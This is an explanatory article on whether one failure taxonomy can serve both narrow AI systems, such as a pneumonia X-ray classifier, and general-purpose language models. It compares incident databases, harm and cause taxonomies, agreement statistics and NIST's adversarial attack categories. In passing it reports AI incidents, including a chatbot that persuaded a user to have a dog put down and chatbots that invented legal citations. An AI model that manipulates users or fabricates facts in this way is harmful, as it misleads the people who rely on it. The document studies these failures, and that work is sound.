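# Whether one taxonomy of AI failures can cover both narrow systems and general-purpose language models

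## What a failure taxonomy is and what it means to standardise one

A failure taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways systems go wrong, with rules for assigning cases to them. Engineers have long kept such taxonomies for machine parts, software bugs and break-ins to computer networks, and medical device regulators use them to sort reports from hospitals and manufacturers. Sorting lets people count failures, compare products or years, and decide where a fix would do the most good. The method is harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because some AI systems do a single job, while people use large language models for almost anything. Engineers, database curators and regulators disagree about whether one set of categories can cover both.

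### One X-ray, two systems

An invented case helps to distinguish the basic terms. A hospital uses a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a few classes, to flag chest X-rays that show pneumonia. It fails to flag the X-ray of a 70-year-old man who has the disease. A doctor then asks a general-purpose AI assistant to read the same X-ray. The assistant also misses the pneumonia. It writes that the lungs look the same as on last year's scan, although the man had no scan last year, and it recommends a drug.

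A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what its makers specified or intended, or what its users could reasonably expect. The classifier fails once. The assistant fails at least twice, when it misses the pneumonia and when it makes up a scan. Whether the drug is a further failure depends on what the doctor asked for and whether the drug suits the patient. Electropedia's *failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term more narrowly as "loss of ability to perform as required". That definition fits a valve that no longer opens, but it leaves out the failures of a classifier that never learned to see pneumonia in old men, because that classifier has not lost any ability.

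A *failure mode* is a recurring way of failing, described so that people can recognise separate events as the same kind. For a valve, Electropedia gives the example "does not open". For the missed pneumonia, the mode is a false negative, which means the system missed a disease that was present. The *failure cause* is what brought the failure about. The classifier might have missed the pneumonia because it learned mostly from X-rays of younger patients, while the assistant's false negative might have a different cause. According to Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024), a cause can originate in a product's specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance.

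*Harm* is the damage a failure does to people, property or the environment. The failure does harm if the man starts treatment three days late and gets worse, but not if a radiologist catches the mistake within the hour. An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly caused it. One database may therefore include the mistake the radiologist caught while another leaves it out.

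The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, keeps separate lists of codes for observed problems, investigation findings and health impacts. Its coding guide, IMDRF (2026), includes a case much like the classifier's. Software for chest X-rays failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care. The guide codes the observed problem as "False Negative Result". Investigators found that the training data held too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and the guide codes this finding as a problem in AI training and validation. It codes delayed diagnosis and delayed treatment as health impacts. The review *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* lists comparisons with non-existent earlier reports, which resemble the assistant's invented scan, among the errors of language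 models in radiology.

A taxonomy can sort failures by any of these things. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) sorts by mode. It gives eight categories, including fabrication, omission and self-contradiction, for errors made on chest X-rays by vision-language models, which take in both images and text. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) sorts by technical cause and links each cause to the system's goal and methods. Other taxonomies sort by harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research centre, with categories such as harm to physical health and financial loss. The missed pneumonia could therefore be correctly recorded as an omission in one database, as a bias in training data in another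 and as harm to health in a third.

Published lists of AI failures do not always sort them by one principle. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, count both hallucination and malicious use as failure modes. In the terms above, hallucination (output that is fluent and false) is a way of failing, while malicious use is closer to a cause. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a system can cause harm even when it meets its specification, and that safety work must therefore start from the harm. A taxonomy of harms can include such a case, but a taxonomy of failures may not.

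### Narrow and general systems

We need a standard to call an output a failure. This is usually a *specification*, which states what inputs a system will get and what counts as a correct output. A *narrow system* is an AI system built and specified for one task, such as finding pneumonia on X-rays. A *general-purpose model*, usually a large language model, is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list in advance. A specification for the pneumonia system could be a single sentence saying that it takes frontal chest X-rays of adults and outputs a flag if and only if the patient has pneumonia. Nobody could write such a sentence for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf argues that without defined operating conditions, the risks of general models become intractable to evaluate because the models have too many possible applications.

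Even a narrow system's specification can be wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference in computer engineering, says that a service may fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the hospital's specification never mentioned patients with chronic lung disease, the classifier could pass every specified test and still miss the patients who most need it.

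The difference between narrow and general systems is one of degree, and it shifts with how people set a system up. Wang and Li gave the same X-rays to the same models with different instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made errors in 86.9% of its answers when asked to describe everything visible, and in 29.8% when asked a yes/no question about whether one particular finding was present. This improvement should be read with caution because the right answer to 79% of the yes/no questions was yes, and two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, kept their error rates near 21% largely by answering yes by default. Those two models scored at or close to chance when Wang and Li gave equal weight to questions whose answer was yes and questions whose answer was no. Still, a yes/no question fixes the task and the form of a correct answer for a general model, much as a specification does for a narrow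 one.

Narrow systems can also become broader. In IMDRF's pneumonia case, the problem appeared only after the manufacturer updated the software to better detect other diseases. Generality is separate from skill. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that general-purpose models from late 2025 made substantial progress over the previous generation, although GPT-5.1 gained no significant benefit from seeing the images.

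### What people ask of a taxonomy

The best-known list of requirements for a taxonomy comes from computer security. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted categories that do not overlap, that together include every possibility, and that are clear enough for different people to classify the same case the same way. They also wanted categories that people in the field would accept and could learn from. They added that a taxonomy only approximates reality, so even a satisfactory one will fall short somewhere.

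Overlapping categories make counts unreliable. Howard and Longstaff give the example of a list that contains both "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that stays inactive until some condition triggers it), when a virus may contain a logic bomb. The assistant's imaginary scan poses a similar problem for Wang and Li's categories. One careful reader could file it under "fabrication" and another under "detail fabrication", and the two would then report different totals from the same evidence.

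*Coverage* is the share of observed failures that fit a defined category rather than the *residual category*, the "other" class for cases that fit nowhere else. If 30 of 200 failures end up under "other", coverage is 85%. Any list can include every case if it has an "other" class, so how many cases fall into that class matters more than whether it exists. IMDRF has separate codes for cases that no available term describes and cases about which the reporter knows too little. Only the first code is evidence of a gap in the list, and the guide tells coders who keep choosing that code to consider proposing a new term.

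A precise definition can exclude much of what goes wrong in a case. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a failure mode for clinical statements that the image does not support. They exclude findings that the model leaves out and anything that nobody could judge from the image alone. The sentence "no sign of pneumonia" would therefore count, but a failure to mention pneumonia would not, and neither would the invented scan or the drug. That scope suits a category meant for checking statements against images, but a taxonomy of everything that can go wrong with the assistant would need to cover those failures too.

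Using a taxonomy consistently depends as much on its rules as on its names. An infusion pump that sounds an alarm because its tank is empty has worked as designed, so IMDRF tells coders in its guide not to record the alarm as a malfunction. It also tells them to read a code's full definition before choosing it, and to pick the most detailed term that fits. However, IMDRF (2020), the document that sets out the terminology, describes a trade-off between how finely a list describes events and how easily people can use it. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether taxonomies of AI incidents can avoid overlaps and cover every case without becoming too coarse to be informative.

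A failure taxonomy should help people prevent failures, which is what justifies the work of building one. At IBM, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, had programmers label each software defect by the kind of correction it needed. They then related each kind to a stage of development. Defects of "function", which call for a formal design change, ought to be rare by the last round of testing. In one troubled component they had grown to almost half of the total, a sign that the design needed another review and that more testing alone would not help. The researchers knew of the component's troubles before they classified its defects, so the pilot shows only that the counts would have revealed the problem. Still, it illustrates that a category is useful when people can tell from a rise in its count what to fix.

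### Four things to standardise

People who call for "standardised" failure reporting may mean any of four things, and later disputes often turn on which.

The most modest form of standardisation is a shared vocabulary, in which "failure" and "harm" mean the same thing to everyone, but even this is not in place. Khlaaf notes that "failure", "error" and "fault" vary in meaning across standards and domains, and she adopts the definitions from one international standard for software engineering. Two hospitals with a common vocabulary could understand each other's accounts of the missed pneumonia even if each wrote it up differently.

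Standardising the fields of a record means agreeing on what every report must cover, such as what the system did, what the investigators found and what happened to the patient. IMDRF expects every report to include at least one code from each of seven groups, even if the code only records that the information is missing. A body could require the same fields but let reporters fill them in with free text.

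A standard category list also fixes the permitted answers. "False Negative Result" has the same definition and code, A090803, wherever it appears. Such a standard need not cover reporting rules. IMDRF's 2020 terminology fixes terms and codes but lets each regulator decide which events manufacturers have to report, so two countries with identical lists can have very different totals simply because their reporting rules differ. Manufacturers may also add finer terms for their own use.

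The last thing that could be standardised is the test procedure, which covers the inputs and instructions a system gets and how its output is scored. Wang and Li ran 856 X-rays through six models with three kinds of question, making 15,408 evaluations, and used keyword matching to look for errors in each one. Another laboratory could adopt their eight categories but ask different questions, and its error rates would not be comparable with theirs. Conversely, two laboratories could run the same test and sort the errors into different categories. Someone who wants common fields and a common vocabulary may therefore not disagree with someone who wants separate category lists, though both may believe they disagree about "standardisation".

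### Measuring agreement and overlap

Two numbers recur in arguments about taxonomies. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators, the people who assign cases to categories, agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that two annotators each label 100 errors from X-ray reports as either omissions or fabrications, with this result:

| | B chooses omission | B chooses fabrication |
|---|---|---|
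| **A chooses omission** | 40 | 10 |
| **A chooses fabrication** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 cases, so observed agreement is 80%. Each annotator chose "omission" half the time. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "omission" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both "fabrication" in another 25%, which makes expected agreement 50%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected, divided by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

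kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Two automated judges in Wang and Li's study agreed on 97.4% of records, but their kappa was only 0.515, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 95%. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because two annotators who share a misunderstanding will also agree.

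Jaccard overlap compares two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items in both together. If two taxonomies have 20 codes each and share 5, they contain 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 distinct codes, so their overlap is 5/35, or about 0.14. This is lower than many people would guess, since a quarter of each list is shared.

The result depends on what counts as the same item. IMDRF's "false negative result" and Wang and Li's "omission" would both cover the missed pneumonia, but a comparison by name would count them as different codes. A *crosswalk*, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, can correct for this, though somebody has to judge each match. Differences in size also lower the score. A list of 5 broad codes that is entirely contained in a list of 20 scores only 5/20, or 0.25, even though the two do not conflict.

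### The positions

Supporters of a single framework hold that one set of categories can cover the failures of both the pneumonia classifier and the general-purpose assistant. Those who favour separate taxonomies think general-purpose models fail in ways different enough to need their own categories. As a compromise, everyone could share a small upper layer of broad terms, with detailed local codes beneath it. Others would keep several complete taxonomies and describe each incident in more than one.

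## The case for one framework for all AI systems

Supporters of a single framework argue that people should sort AI failures the same way for every system, because the main reason to record failures is to prevent harm, and the harm does not depend on the kind of system behind it. For example, if a man's pneumonia treatment starts three days late, he is just as ill whether a classifier or a general-purpose assistant missed the disease. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts by harm partly so that the taxonomy does not depend on any technology or setting.

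Many causes of failure also recur across systems. An X-ray classifier can fail because its training data included too few elderly patients, and a language model can fail in a rare dialect because its training data included too little of that dialect. An engineer could apply what they learned from one failure to the other, but only if the records show that the two are alike.

A single product can also combine both kinds of system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers can customise a language model and connect it to other systems. Suppose the hospital's assistant sends each X-ray to the classifier and bases its report on the classifier's flag. With separate taxonomies, someone classifying a failure would have to know which system had caused it before choosing a taxonomy, and public reports often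 leave out such details.

Supporters add that people can pool lessons only if their records share categories. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both showed a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differed substantially, probably because the two define harm and gather reports differently. Recommendations drawn from them might therefore conflict, and readers might not be able to find out why. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in published lists of AI risks, where "privacy" could mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens. On average, the lists it reviewed covered only 8 of the 24 kinds of risk it identified.

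### A taxonomy of causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies the causes of failure for every kind of system in one scheme. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect public reports, mostly from the news, of harm and near harm involving AI. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* describes its three linked lists. The first covers the system's goal, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". The second covers the methods its makers used, such as "Transformer Neural Network". The third covers technical causes of failure, such as "Distributional Bias" (roughly, training data that represents some cases better than others). The links let a developer of face recognition software look up what went wrong in earlier face recognition incidents.

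Annotators can add a tag to the lists when none fits, giving it a name of one to three words and a short description. Pittaras and McGregor kept the tags general so that each would apply to many incidents. For example, they preferred "Clustering" to the name of a specific clustering algorithm.

News reports seldom explain how a system works, so annotators mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they only think it probable. They also attach the passage that supports the label and can add their reasoning. They then work from what a report states towards what it leaves out:

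1. Label the system's goal, which the report nearly always makes clear.
2. Find earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods other annotators assigned to them.
3. Gather what specialists know about systems of this kind.
4. Choose the likely methods in light of all this.
5. Search the database again, this time for incidents with the same methods.
6. Choose the likely failure causes, using the report, specialist knowledge and the causes recorded for the earlier incidents.

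Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the process with incident 72 in the database. In October 2017 a Palestinian worker wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police relied on the automatic translation and arrested him, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017).

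The goal, "Translation", comes directly from the news reports. Pittaras and McGregor use it to find two earlier incidents: Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Specialists know that translation systems can pick up biases from their data and do badly in languages with little training text. The news reports add that Facebook was moving to neural networks for translation and that Arabic is hard to translate because it has many dialects. From this, Pittaras and McGregor infer the methods "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" and the causes "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

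These causes are plausible, and they suggest that training the system on more Arabic would help. They are still inferences, because none of the passages that Pittaras and McGregor cite describes Facebook's training data. GMF also records only technical causes, so the list leaves out what may have been the easiest failure to prevent. According to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives to GMF later.

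In the first trial, annotators labeled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 51% of the labels as only "potential". These informed guesses can help an investigator decide where to look, but they are a weak basis for statistics. Each incident had 3.78 causes on average, partly because one cause can hide another. For example, a model may have a bias that its makers cannot diagnose because the model is opaque.

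Later counts offer some support for the claim that causes recur. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "Generalization Failure", a failure to cope with cases unlike those in training, as a known cause of 68 incidents. The two most common goals on the page, autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), cover at most 61 incidents, so the 68 must involve at least three goals. This shows that the cause recurs across tasks, but not that it recurs across narrow and general systems, since all three tasks could be narrow. Chatbots account for only 18 incidents on the page.

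The method may also exaggerate how often causes recur. Annotators look up the causes of similar incidents before they assign one, so an early guess can spread to later cases. "Known" labels should be less prone to this than "potential" ones.

GMF does not fit every incident in the database. Paeth and colleagues note that some AI systems do harm without any technical failure, such as when someone uses a working image generator to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person. A common framework has to sort those cases by something other than technical cause.

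### Taxonomies of harm

Hoffmann and Frase built the AI Harm Framework at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to sort cases by harm. For a case to count, there must be an AI system, someone or something that was or could have been harmed, the harm or potential harm itself, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour. The link exists if the harm would not have happened had the AI been absent or behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless train hit a wall, because the AI did not contribute to it. Staff had not applied the train's brakes after maintenance. They include the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in 2018, because the car's model was slow to recognise her. They also include deepfake pornography, even though the AI does what its user wants.

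The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as bias or a violation of rights. Hoffmann and Frase separated them because people agree more readily about tangible harm. Each type has its own categories and an "Other" class, and organisations can add categories or define existing ones more precisely. The framework also separates harm that happened (an "event") from harm that reasonably could have (an "issue"). In Hoffmann and Frase's version for the AI Incident Database, an issue is a "near-miss" if only luck or an unusual intervention prevented tangible harm.

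The missed pneumonia is an event of harm to physical health if the man gets worse. It is a near-miss if a radiologist who happened to be passing caught the mistake just in time. The annotator can make these decisions without knowing whether a classifier or a general-purpose assistant read the X-ray. Hoffmann and Frase mention a similar case, in which a faulty AI tool misdiagnoses cancer in hospital patients.

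Abercrombie and colleagues offer a finer list of 69 specific harms, grouped into nine types. They developed it from more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, working with volunteers from several professions and countries. Annotators can assign several harms to one incident. They mark a harm as "actual" if the sources state it happened and "potential" if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. If the man's health declines, they would choose "personal health deterioration", again regardless of the system.

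These harm taxonomies can cover both narrow and general AI, but they differ on whether to include systems that are not AI. Hoffmann and Frase describe a formula for estimating kidney function that understated the risk to African-American patients. Their taxonomy for the AI Incident Database excludes the case because the formula is not AI. Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy also covers algorithms and automation, so it could include the case.

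### The MIT taxonomies and the X-ray example

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and designed two taxonomies to sort them. The causal taxonomy has three parts:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI caused the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
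- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "Other" option for cases that are mixed or unclear.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues note that it extends an earlier taxonomy of language model risks. Categories first designed for general-purpose models can therefore be extended to other systems, at least in principle.

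Slattery and colleagues designed the taxonomies for risks, but people also use them to label incidents. One reasonable classification of the failures in the X-ray example is as follows:

| | Classifier misses pneumonia | Assistant misses pneumonia | Assistant invents earlier scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | AI | AI | AI |
| **Intent** | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| **Timing** | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
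| **Subdomain** | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness | False or misleading information |

The two missed diagnoses receive the same labels, as supporters of a common framework would hope. The invented scan is unlike any of the classifier's failures, but it still fits an existing subdomain.

If the classifier failed because its training data included too few elderly patients, an annotator could instead choose "unequal performance across groups". The annotator could also record the entity as human, because the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists the choice of poor training data among human causes. The labels depend on whether the annotator classifies the missed diagnosis or the decision that led to it. A common framework would need a rule for which of these to classify, or annotators could put identical failures in different categories.

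### How much of the AI Incident Database has labels

According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any taxonomy hosted by the AI Incident Database to all of its incidents. The database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries: CSET's, GMF and MIT's. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, out of more than 750. In 2026, the database's MIT page showed labels for 988 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page covers 1,600 incidents from the database.

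The AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* reports that CSET applied an earlier taxonomy to every incident then in the database. Hoffmann and Frase put the number of those annotations at 100. The database has since grown much faster than the number of hand-made labels.

Labour explains part of the gap. In the GMF trial, each incident took 20 to 30 minutes when annotators also had to create tags, and 3 to 5 minutes when the tags already existed. At the faster rate, one person could label 1,600 incidents in about 80 to 130 hours, assuming a complete set of tags and short reports. More labour would not help with incidents that involve no technical failure, because they fall outside GMF's scope.

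Language models have greatly reduced the labour of classifying incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to read the reports on every incident and assign MIT labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, which is separate from the database's own site, now displays automatic MIT labels for the whole database. This weakens the objection that a common framework is impractical at scale, but it does not show that the labels are right, and the Initiative acknowledges that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the tool's ratings of harm severity may differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

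### Are the categories too coarse?

The main objection to these frameworks is that they cover everything only because their categories are so broad. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on the database's site, 253, or about 26%, fall into one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". That subdomain contains all but 8 of the 261 incidents in its domain, "AI safety, failures and limitations". It covers systems that do not perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which could include a car that fails to detect a cyclist, a bad translation, or either missed pneumonia.

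An engineer can't work out what to fix from a label like "lack of capability or robustness". The classifier may need more X-rays from elderly patients. The assistant may have made little use of the image, in which case more X-rays of the same kind might not help. Managers at IBM could conclude from a rise in "function" defects that a design needed another review, but all they could conclude from a rise in failures with this label is that more systems have failed.

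GMF is more specific, but some of its common tags have the same weakness. "Generalization Failure" explains little except that a system could not handle a new case. "Misinformation Generation Hazard", which annotators recorded as a known cause of 36 incidents, describes what a system does more than why it does it. An engineer would need a further layer of causes beneath such tags.

People who built the broad frameworks accept much of this criticism. Abercrombie and colleagues warn that their categories may not match how developers design systems, which would make them less useful to developers. Slattery and colleagues write that their repository gives up some precision to be comprehensive and does not capture how likely or severe a risk is. Mylius found that the MIT domain taxonomy lacked specific categories for physical harm and financial loss, so he added a severity scale with ten categories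 based on CSET's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has since expanded the scale to 13 categories. So even a project that classifies every incident in the same way uses more than one list.

Supporters can reply that regulators, as well as engineers, need the records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. A regulator deciding whether to hire fraud investigators or software testers could use that comparison, which would be harder to make with separate lists for each kind of system. Although the trend is only indicative, because it comes from voluntary reports and automatic labels, broad categories are well suited to this kind of question.

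Organisations can also add detail without giving up the common categories. CSET's framework lets them define their own subcategories, and GMF's annotators can create narrower tags. A hospital could divide "lack of capability or robustness" into missed findings, false alarms and errors on particular groups of patients. It could still compare its total for the whole category with a car maker's, but only another hospital with the same subcategories could learn from the details. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, might benefit from a taxonomy made for that field.

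## The case for separate taxonomies

Supporters of separate taxonomies argue that if one list has to cover both a pneumonia classifier and a general-purpose assistant, its categories will be too vague to help anyone fix either system. Standards bodies, researchers and lawmakers have already written separate lists or rules for some kinds of AI, although they draw the dividing line in different places.

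### What a fixed task makes possible

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) made the argument with an example much like the hospital's. In comments on a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a standard on testing AI systems, the Forum compared a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays with an advanced general-purpose model. Nobody can prove mathematically that the classifier will always behave correctly, but its inputs and outputs are tightly constrained and people understand its risks well, so it is fairly easy to specify what tests it should pass. A general-purpose model handles a far wider range of inputs and outputs, and its developers can't easily say in advance what it will be able to do or what could go wrong.

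The same reasoning applies to categories of failure. The classifier either flags a patient or does not, and the patient either has pneumonia or does not. Two errors are therefore possible: flagging a patient without pneumonia and failing to flag a patient with it. Every wrong answer is exactly one of these, so the list meets Howard and Longstaff's demand for categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. An engineer could write the list before running the classifier on any patient.

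Nobody could derive a list of the assistant's errors in this way. The assistant might miss the pneumonia, invent an earlier scan, place the infection in the wrong lung, recommend a drug the patient is allergic to, or include details from someone else's file. People add to the list as they notice new kinds of error, and they can't know when it is complete.

The classifier's list is complete only for wrong answers to the specified question. It does not cover gaps in the specification itself, and it omits causes, some of which the classifier may share with the assistant.

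The Forum is not a neutral party on whether developers' existing practices should become the standard. It describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit", its member firms develop advanced general-purpose models, and it recommended that NIST draw on testing practices from the Forum's own technical reports. Its comparison of the two systems still holds, regardless of who makes it.

The Forum asked for an appendix with separate guidance on testing *advanced* general-purpose models, which is a milder request than a call for two taxonomies. The appendix would extend established standards rather than replace them. The Forum was particularly concerned about capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could lead to rapid, irreversible, large-scale harm. The X-ray comparison supports a broader division, because a basic chatbot accepts almost as wide a range of questions as an advanced one.

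The Forum also wanted the standard to distinguish models from the systems built with them. Deployed systems usually add safeguards, so they often behave differently from the underlying model. Some risks can be meaningfully evaluated only in a particular application. This distinction complicates any division by type of model. If the hospital restricts its assistant to answering whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, the two-error list works for the assistant too, provided that it always answers yes or no. The same model would need a much longer list if the hospital let it write full reports.

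### Separate categories for attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has separate taxonomies for failures caused by attackers, one for predictive AI, such as the pneumonia classifier, and one for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Neither covers ordinary inaccuracy, so the missed pneumonia would be included only if someone had tampered with the system.

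Both taxonomies sort attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. They share three objectives:

- **Availability breakdown:** disrupting other people's access to the system.
- **Integrity violation:** making the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise:** obtaining restricted information, such as training data or details of the model.

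The generative taxonomy adds *misuse enablement*, in which someone gets around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. The classifier has no equivalent because its only output is a flag, so its owner has no harmful content to withhold. A general-purpose model can do many things, including some that its owner would rather it did not do for anyone.

The two taxonomies differ more in their specific types of attack than in their top-level categories, so the attack types seem to support a split more strongly than the one added objective does. Vassilev and colleagues give each category an identification number and reuse it when the category appears in both taxonomies, so the overlap is easy to count. At the top level, the predictive taxonomy has four categories (the three shared objectives and supply chain attacks). The generative taxonomy has the same four plus misuse, so the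 Jaccard overlap is 4/5, or 0.80. Below the top level, the index lists 15 distinct types of attack for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, with 5 in common. That makes 15 + 13 − 5 = 23 types altogether and an overlap of 5/23, or about 0.22.

The lower figure slightly understates the overlap. Vassilev and colleagues say that "model extraction", a predictive AI attack, also applies to generative AI, but their index lists it only under predictive AI. Counting it under both raises the overlap to 6/23, or about 0.26, which is still far below the overlap at the top.

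Whether one taxonomy is enough depends on what someone wants to know. An analyst comparing attackers' aims across all AI systems could use one list with an extra category for misuse. An engineer defending a particular system would get little from most of the detailed types in the taxonomy for the other kind of system. Some of these differences reflect how the systems work, so they would remain even if the two lists were in one document. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, whereas an image classifier receives only images. A generative system may also involve several organisations, with one training the underlying model and others adapting it, which creates more points at which something can go wrong.

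NIST's division between predictive and generative AI also doesn't match the one between narrow and general systems. A program that only produces artificial X-rays for medical students is generative but narrow. Vassilev and colleagues note that people can also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The hospital's assistant performs a predictive task when it answers yes or no about pneumonia, so a security team might need to consult both taxonomies for one product.

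### A failure taxonomy for generative AI

Li and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures for generative AI alone. They searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository by hand for incidents in which a generative system was at fault, and found 499. They started from a taxonomy of AI system failures that Raji and colleagues had published in 2022 after reviewing 283 incidents, and used the MIT causal taxonomy to think of failure modes that might be missing.

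They made the older categories more specific to generative AI. For example, they split "Implementation Failures" into three modes: hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual norms, which includes producing gibberish. They also added modes for the way people use a system, because Raji and colleagues had focused on engineering and many of the 499 incidents had more to do with users. The final taxonomy has 14 modes in four categories:

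| Category | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |
| **Development and evaluation** | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
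| **Design** | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| **Release** | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations (3) |

An incident can have several modes, so the numbers add up to more than 499. When a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up, for instance, Li and colleagues record both hallucination by the system and improper use by the lawyer, who should have checked them. About 60% of incidents involved a use-related mode and 40% involved malicious use, mostly deepfakes for impersonation, political deception, pornography or fraud. Hallucination appeared in only 11% of incidents.

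Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They practised together on a random 10%, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. They do not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to know whether another team would get similar counts. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed that harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though this had been the wrong decision.

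The incidents came from public reports, which probably overrepresent some failures and miss others. Li and colleagues expect reporters to favour sensational stories such as deepfakes, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during development. People who secretly use a chatbot at work or university are also unlikely to report themselves. The 40% figure therefore covers only publicly reported incidents, and malicious use may account for a much smaller share of all failures.

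#### Does generative AI fail differently?

Li and colleagues argue that generative AI does harm in different ways from older AI. They mainly compare their findings with a 2024 study by Velázquez and colleagues, who examined 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI. In that study, most harm fell on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake, and that malicious use was the most common failure mode.

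The contrast is suggestive, but the two studies differ in more than the kind of AI. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues classified them by hand using their own categories. The earlier study also covered a wide range of systems, not just narrow ones. A better test would have the same people apply the same categories to both kinds of system, which requires a common taxonomy, at least for the study.

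The added categories help people decide what to do. Hallucination was the failure mode most often linked to harm to users, and a developer can look for it by testing the model. Testing for accuracy would do nothing about a deepfake that looks exactly as its maker intended. For those cases, Li and colleagues recommend measures such as tracking where content came from and detecting synthetic images. A list of only engineering failures would have had no suitable category for a large part of the incidents they studied.

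However, many cases of malicious use, such as deepfakes from a working image generator, involve no system failure. Of the 557 mode labels in the study, 308, or about 55%, are use-related. A taxonomy strictly of system failures would have to exclude many of these, and would then no longer show the clearest difference between generative AI and other AI.

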